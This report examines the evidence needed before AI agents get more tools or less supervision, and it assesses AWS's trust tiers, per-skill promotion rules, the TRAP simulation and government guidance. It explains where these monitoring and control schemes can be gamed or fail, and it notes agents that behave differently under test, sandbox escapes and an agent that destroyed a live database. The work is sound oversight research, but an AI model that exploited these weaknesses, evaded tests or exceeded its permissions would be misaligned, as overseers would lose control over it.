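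Evidence of reliability also goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. A new version can be better on average and still make an error that the old one never made. Even fixing a bug found during a test produces a new version, and error-free runs from before the fix don't automatically count as evidence that the new version is reliable.

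Testing an agent on a random sample of customer messages shows how often it fails on ordinary messages, but an attacker chooses what the agent sees and will search for a message that makes the agent fail. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who holds back until the test is over. The agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. This is a realistic concern because GPT-6 Astra often mentioned being evaluated during Apollo Research's tests.

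### The evidence an expansion would need

The amount of evidence should depend on what each tool can do. Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. They present this as a design rule, without experiments showing how much higher the marks should be. The 3/n rule is one way to set the marks.

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that each tool causes an expected loss of less than £100 a month. If the agent uses a tool n times a month and a harmful error costs s, the highest tolerable error rate is 100 / (n × s), and the number of clean runs needed to show it is about 3 × n × s / 100. With invented but plausible figures:

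| Tool | Uses a month | Cost of an error | Highest tolerable rate | Clean runs needed | Months of normal use to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to £50 | 1,000 | £40 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Refund without limit | 50 | £2,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 |
| Write to the accounts database | 20 | £500,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 | 15,000 |

The last column depends only on the cost of an error, because using a tool more often supplies evidence faster but also increases exposure, and the two effects cancel out. A few weeks of supervised work could provide the evidence needed for small refunds, but the database tool would require more than a thousand years. Simulation could produce 300,000 runs quickly, but the shop would struggle to write that many different and realistic scenarios. Even if the agent never failed, no test the shop could realistically run would justify letting it write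 to the database unsupervised.

For tools where the numbers are within reach, an upper bound is only one part of the evidence. Before giving the agent more tools or less supervision, the shop would need:

1. The rate of wrong choices on the full new catalogue, for each tool, including requests that no tool fits. It should count a wrong choice that only reads data separately from one that moves money or deletes something.
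2. The share of quiet failures that the agent detects, with plausible wrong values and incomplete data from each tool it relies on. The false-alarm rate on calls that worked belongs beside it, along with a record of whether the agent could have discovered the problem before it acted.
3. What the agent does after a failure when more powerful tools are available. The result should show how often it exceeded its authority, used more power than the task needed, skipped a protective step or gave the customer a false report.
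4. The success rate of attacks designed for this agent and its new combination of tools, over many attempts. The shop should keep this separate from the ordinary error rate and estimate how often attacks will occur.
5. Pass^k on repeated runs, with the number of attempts and the length of the runs close to what the agent will face in use. An agent that will run all day needs tests that last all day.
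6. An upper bound on harmful errors for each tool, matched to the cost of an error. It should come from varied cases that the developer didn't use to tune the agent, under a pass mark set in advance, and from what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it.
7. A record of the exact model, prompt, tools and permissions behind every result, and a list of changes that trigger a new test. For a reworded reply template, a short test may do. A new model, or a new tool that can move money, calls for repeating all of the tests that the change could affect.

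## Limits on damage and staged autonomy

Collecting this evidence takes weeks for a small-refund tool and is practically impossible for a tool that writes to the accounts database. A shop could instead limit how much damage an error can do, so that the error rate matters less. If such a limit works, even an unreliable agent can safely run unsupervised, and safe autonomy would not require reliable tool use.

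### Three unreliable agents

Suppose that three agents each get one tool call in ten wrong, and that nobody checks their work as they go.

One of them writes code for the shop's website in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that the shop deletes every night. If the agent wipes the database there, only a copy is lost. This looks safe as long as someone reviews the code before it goes live and the isolation holds, but isolation sometimes fails. Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. An agent that gets a tenth of its calls wrong is presumably worse at breaking out than these were, but it could still get out by accident. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when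 it found a token that gave access to the live data.

Another agent answers staff questions with read-only tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that an agent that can only read a database cannot affect it. But the agent can still leak what it reads, and the risk grows if it keeps sensitive data in memory between sessions. It can also overwhelm another company's system with requests. People or other software may also act on a wrong answer, for example by ordering far too much stock because the agent invented an inventory figure. An agent that summarises public product pages is probably safe, but one that reads customer records and can open web pages isn't.

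The last agent handles support tickets, and the shop can undo every change it makes. Dayos, an automation company in an IMDA case study, has a similar arrangement for its internal IT requests. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks, on the reasoning that Dayos can reverse any mistake without lasting damage. That seems too optimistic for access requests, because Dayos can cancel access that the agent granted to the wrong person but can't undo what that person read in the meantime.

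Undoing a change can fail in other ways. Some changes create obligations to outsiders, such as a contract or a sale. Backups may be lost along with the data, as PocketOS's were. Small errors also add up: if the agent makes 1,000 changes a day and gets 10% wrong, 1,400 errors accumulate between fortnightly audits. At five minutes each, correcting them would take about 117 hours, assuming someone finds them all and no later change depends on them.

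Each of these agents can be safe despite its error rate, but only if the limit on damage works. Reliable tool use is therefore not strictly necessary for safe autonomy.

### The limit has to be reliable too

If f is the share of errors for which the limit fails, the expected cost of an error is

(1 − f) × cost when the limit holds + f × cost when it fails

Suppose an error costs £1 when the limit holds and £500,000 when it doesn't, and the limit fails for one error in 10,000. The expected cost is then about £51 per error, and £50 of that comes from the limit failing. To reduce that £50 to £1, the limit would have to fail no more than once in 500,000 errors.

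This is still useful, because making a limit reliable is often easier than making an agent reliable. A few lines of code that reject refunds above £50 do the same thing every time, and an engineer can read all of them. IMDA recommends deterministic limits for this reason, and prefers blocking a tool to instructing the agent not to use it. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3 has an agent run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and secure hardware checks every action against it. The agent may still make mistakes below the ceiling, but no mistake or malicious prompt should be able to push the total above it.

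Someone has to check that the limit works, for example by attempting forbidden actions before deployment. Researchers also still need to work out how to prove that "low risk" automated actions really are low risk, according to Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

Reliable tool use is therefore necessary for safe autonomy only when an agent works unsupervised and no dependable limit keeps the damage from its errors small.

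### How AWS would stage autonomy

Limits don't have to stay fixed, and staged autonomy would adjust them to the agent's record. Amazon's cloud division published a detailed design for this in August 2026, AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. It gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

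Accuracy measures whether the agent completes tasks correctly, and safety whether it stays within its boundaries and permitted tools. Consistency is how closely its tool use follows its usual pattern. Compliance covers whether it reasons before acting and follows its guardrails, and efficiency whether it avoids needless retries. The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
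|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2: Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write as well, with a person's approval for high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Anything, with audits only afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, its score has to stay at least five points above the next tier's minimum for the whole window, so reaching T4 requires a score of 96. It moves down as soon as its safety score drops below a separate floor or the software detects a prompt injection.

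The safety floor is needed because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. An agent with a safety score of 0 and perfect scores for everything else would score 80 overall, enough for T3. AWS gives no value for the floor, though, and accuracy has no floor at all. An agent that got every task wrong but scored perfectly on the other four measures would score 75, also enough for T3. If it got only 7 of its last 50 tasks wrong, it would score 96.5, enough for T4. In practice, frequent mistakes would probably lower the other scores too. For example, when people reject an agent's proposed actions, the rejection rate caps its safety score. AWS also offers the weights and tiers only as a starting template, but a shop that used them unchanged could give full access to an agent that gets about one refund in seven wrong.

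The window is also too short for the decision it supports. By the 3/n rule, 50 actions without a harmful error are still consistent with an error rate as high as about 6%. If the score must stay high for a full window, the evidence may cover up to 99 actions, which lowers the bound to about 3%.

A rolling window also gives a bad agent many chances to earn promotion. An agent that makes a harmful error in 5% of its actions has only an 8% chance of completing a particular set of 50 without one. But old errors drop out of the window as the agent keeps working, and on average it would complete its first run of 50 clean actions after about 240 actions. At 1,000 actions a day, that takes less than six hours. A short window suits demotion, which needs to be quick, but promotion needs a much longer record.

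The parts of the design that don't depend on the score look stronger. Software outside the agent checks every tool call, blocks any that no policy permits, and hides tools that the agent's tier doesn't allow. Any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers retesting, and a single unauthorised call in an adversarial test stops the release. If one agent delegates a task to another, the lower of their tiers applies.

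AWS sells the services that the design runs on, and it reports no data on whether agents managed this way do less harm.

### Autonomy for each skill

If an agent has only an overall score, success at one task can earn it permission for another. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) avoids this by tracking each skill separately. An agent could answer product questions alone while a clerk still approves each of its refunds. For each skill, the agent at first only observes, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone.

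Their main measure is the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. An agent moves up only if

ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), ρ(now) ≤ a set limit, and a person authorises the promotion

If a validated scoring method exists, enough of the outputs must also pass it. Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate gets too high or the requests become too unfamiliar.

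Requiring a person to authorise each promotion is better than letting a score widen permissions by itself, because the person can consider what is at stake when the agent uses the skill. But taken literally, the formula would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because a rate of zero can't fall. A more serious problem is that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. And once the agent acts alone, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate that should trigger its demotion becomes much less informative.

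The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had a language model grade the answers, so it measured the quality of the agent's writing but didn't test whether the promotion rule picks safe agents.

### Quick demotion in a simulation

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, did test a promotion and demotion rule, though only in simulation. Their rule, TRAP, calculates a readiness score at each step:

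g = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority. An agent moves up one level after three consecutive scores clearly above its current level. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step, the agent immediately falls to the level that the new score supports.

The researchers generated 100 artificial histories in which an agent's condition worsened for 20 steps and then began to recover. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which requires three consecutive readings to move an agent in either direction, and with a fixed level that never changes. The table shows for how many of the 20 steps, on average, the agent had more authority than its score supported:

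| How the decline happened | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP worked very well when the decline was sudden but was nearly useless when it was gradual, because it responds to how fast the score falls, not how low it gets. For example, a score that slides from 0.70 to 0.40 in steps of 0.06 never triggers a demotion. An agent's level also depended on its history, so two agents in exactly the same condition could be three levels apart.

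Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger for a score that is simply too low, but they haven't tested it. AWS's design has such a trigger, which removes an agent from its tier when its score falls below the bottom of the range. But the score is an average over 50 actions, so it reacts slowly to a sudden change. If accuracy alone fell, a T4 agent that started with a perfect score would have to get 19 tasks in a row wrong before it lost its tier.

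These results describe the rule's logic more than any real agent. The simulation used no language model, its signals were artificial, and its levels granted no actual permissions. It was also given values for trust, stability and risk, which a real deployment would have to measure.

Permissions can also go out of date while an action is waiting. In an example from Shajari, a trading agent gets permission to place an order, and the order joins a queue. Before it goes out, the policy and the agent stay the same, but market conditions change so much that the tests behind the agent's trading limit no longer apply. Shajari's system numbers each version of an agent's authority. The order was permitted under version 41, so when the limit falls and the version becomes 42, the software at the exchange boundary rejects it. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker and doesn't claim that it prevents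 harm in other domains.

### What official guidance asks for

Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), endorses "graduated autonomy". The agencies want organisations to increase an agent's access in phases, evaluate it continuously, and roll back its autonomy in response to failures. They also recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally.

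But for now, the agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", with controls that stop an agent approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. A person has to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions count as high-impact. Until testing methods mature, the agencies would put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They give no figure for how good a record must be before an agent gets more autonomy, which is understandable, since they doubt that existing tests can reliably validate an agent's security.

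The UK's NCSC, one of the co-authors, then published its own interim guidance in August. It urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features.

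Singapore launched the first version of its framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May. IMDA is more open to autonomy than the cyber agencies because it considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. It asks organisations to judge each use by the likelihood and possible impact of errors, including whether the agent can write data as well as read it and whether they can reverse its actions. It then asks them to require approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. IMDA lists payments as an example of irreversible actions, which would cover every refund, but elsewhere it suggests requiring approval only for payments above a set amount.

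IMDA also wants organisations to audit the people who approve an agent's actions, by tracking how often they reject or change those actions and how long each decision takes. A reviewer who approves everything within a second may not be reading the requests. As with the correction rate, though, a low rejection rate could mean that the agent is doing well.

### What a good record can't show

All of these schemes have trouble with rare, severe errors. Suppose the refund agent pays 10,000 small refunds without a harmful error. By the 3/n rule, its error rate on small refunds is probably below 0.03%. But the shop has learned almost nothing about how often the agent would damage the accounts database, because the agent has never written to it. Similarly, an agent in AWS's first tier can only read and list, so the fact that it has never deleted anything is no evidence of good judgment.

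An agent that ignores instructions when it handles £10 refunds will probably ignore them elsewhere, so a bad record on low-stakes tasks is a good reason to refuse wider permissions. A good record is much weaker evidence for granting them, particularly because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

An advocate of staged autonomy can reply that permissions should apply to one task at a time, as Weber and Taneja propose. An agent then couldn't gain database access by handling small refunds well. But stakes also vary within a task, and a thousand £10 refunds are little evidence of how the agent will handle the rare £5,000 one. The shop would have to treat large refunds as a separate skill, and for the most dangerous tools it could never collect enough evidence. A per-task scheme that required such evidence would keep the agent permanently supervised when it used those tools,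 which is sensible but limits how far staged autonomy can go.

Another reply is that a person should approve every irreversible action, whatever the agent's record. If such actions are rare, the approver has fewer requests to read and may read them more carefully. But it can be hard to recognise which actions need approval, as Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, shows. A developer might give standing approval to a command that downloads documentation, and a later command might do the same download and also write a file. CodeBuddy is meant to notice the difference and ask again. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help the approver judge them.

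Quickly withdrawing an agent's permission works well against small, repeated errors. Suppose a newly promoted agent pays 1,000 refunds a day, 0.2% of them are harmful errors, and the shop takes a day to notice one. The agent will make about three harmful errors before it loses its permission, the first and two more during that day, costing roughly £120 in total. If the error is instead a £500,000 mistake in the database, the whole loss happens before anyone withdraws the permission. AWS says its emergency stop typically takes effect within seconds, but someone has to trigger it first, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

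Dayos deals with this by basing its tiers on the type of ticket instead of the agent's score. For the 30% of tickets that are moderately severe, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. For the most severe 10%, such as security changes and updates to live systems, the agent does nothing, even if it has reset many passwords correctly. Dayos says it will reconsider some of these once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work in real use.
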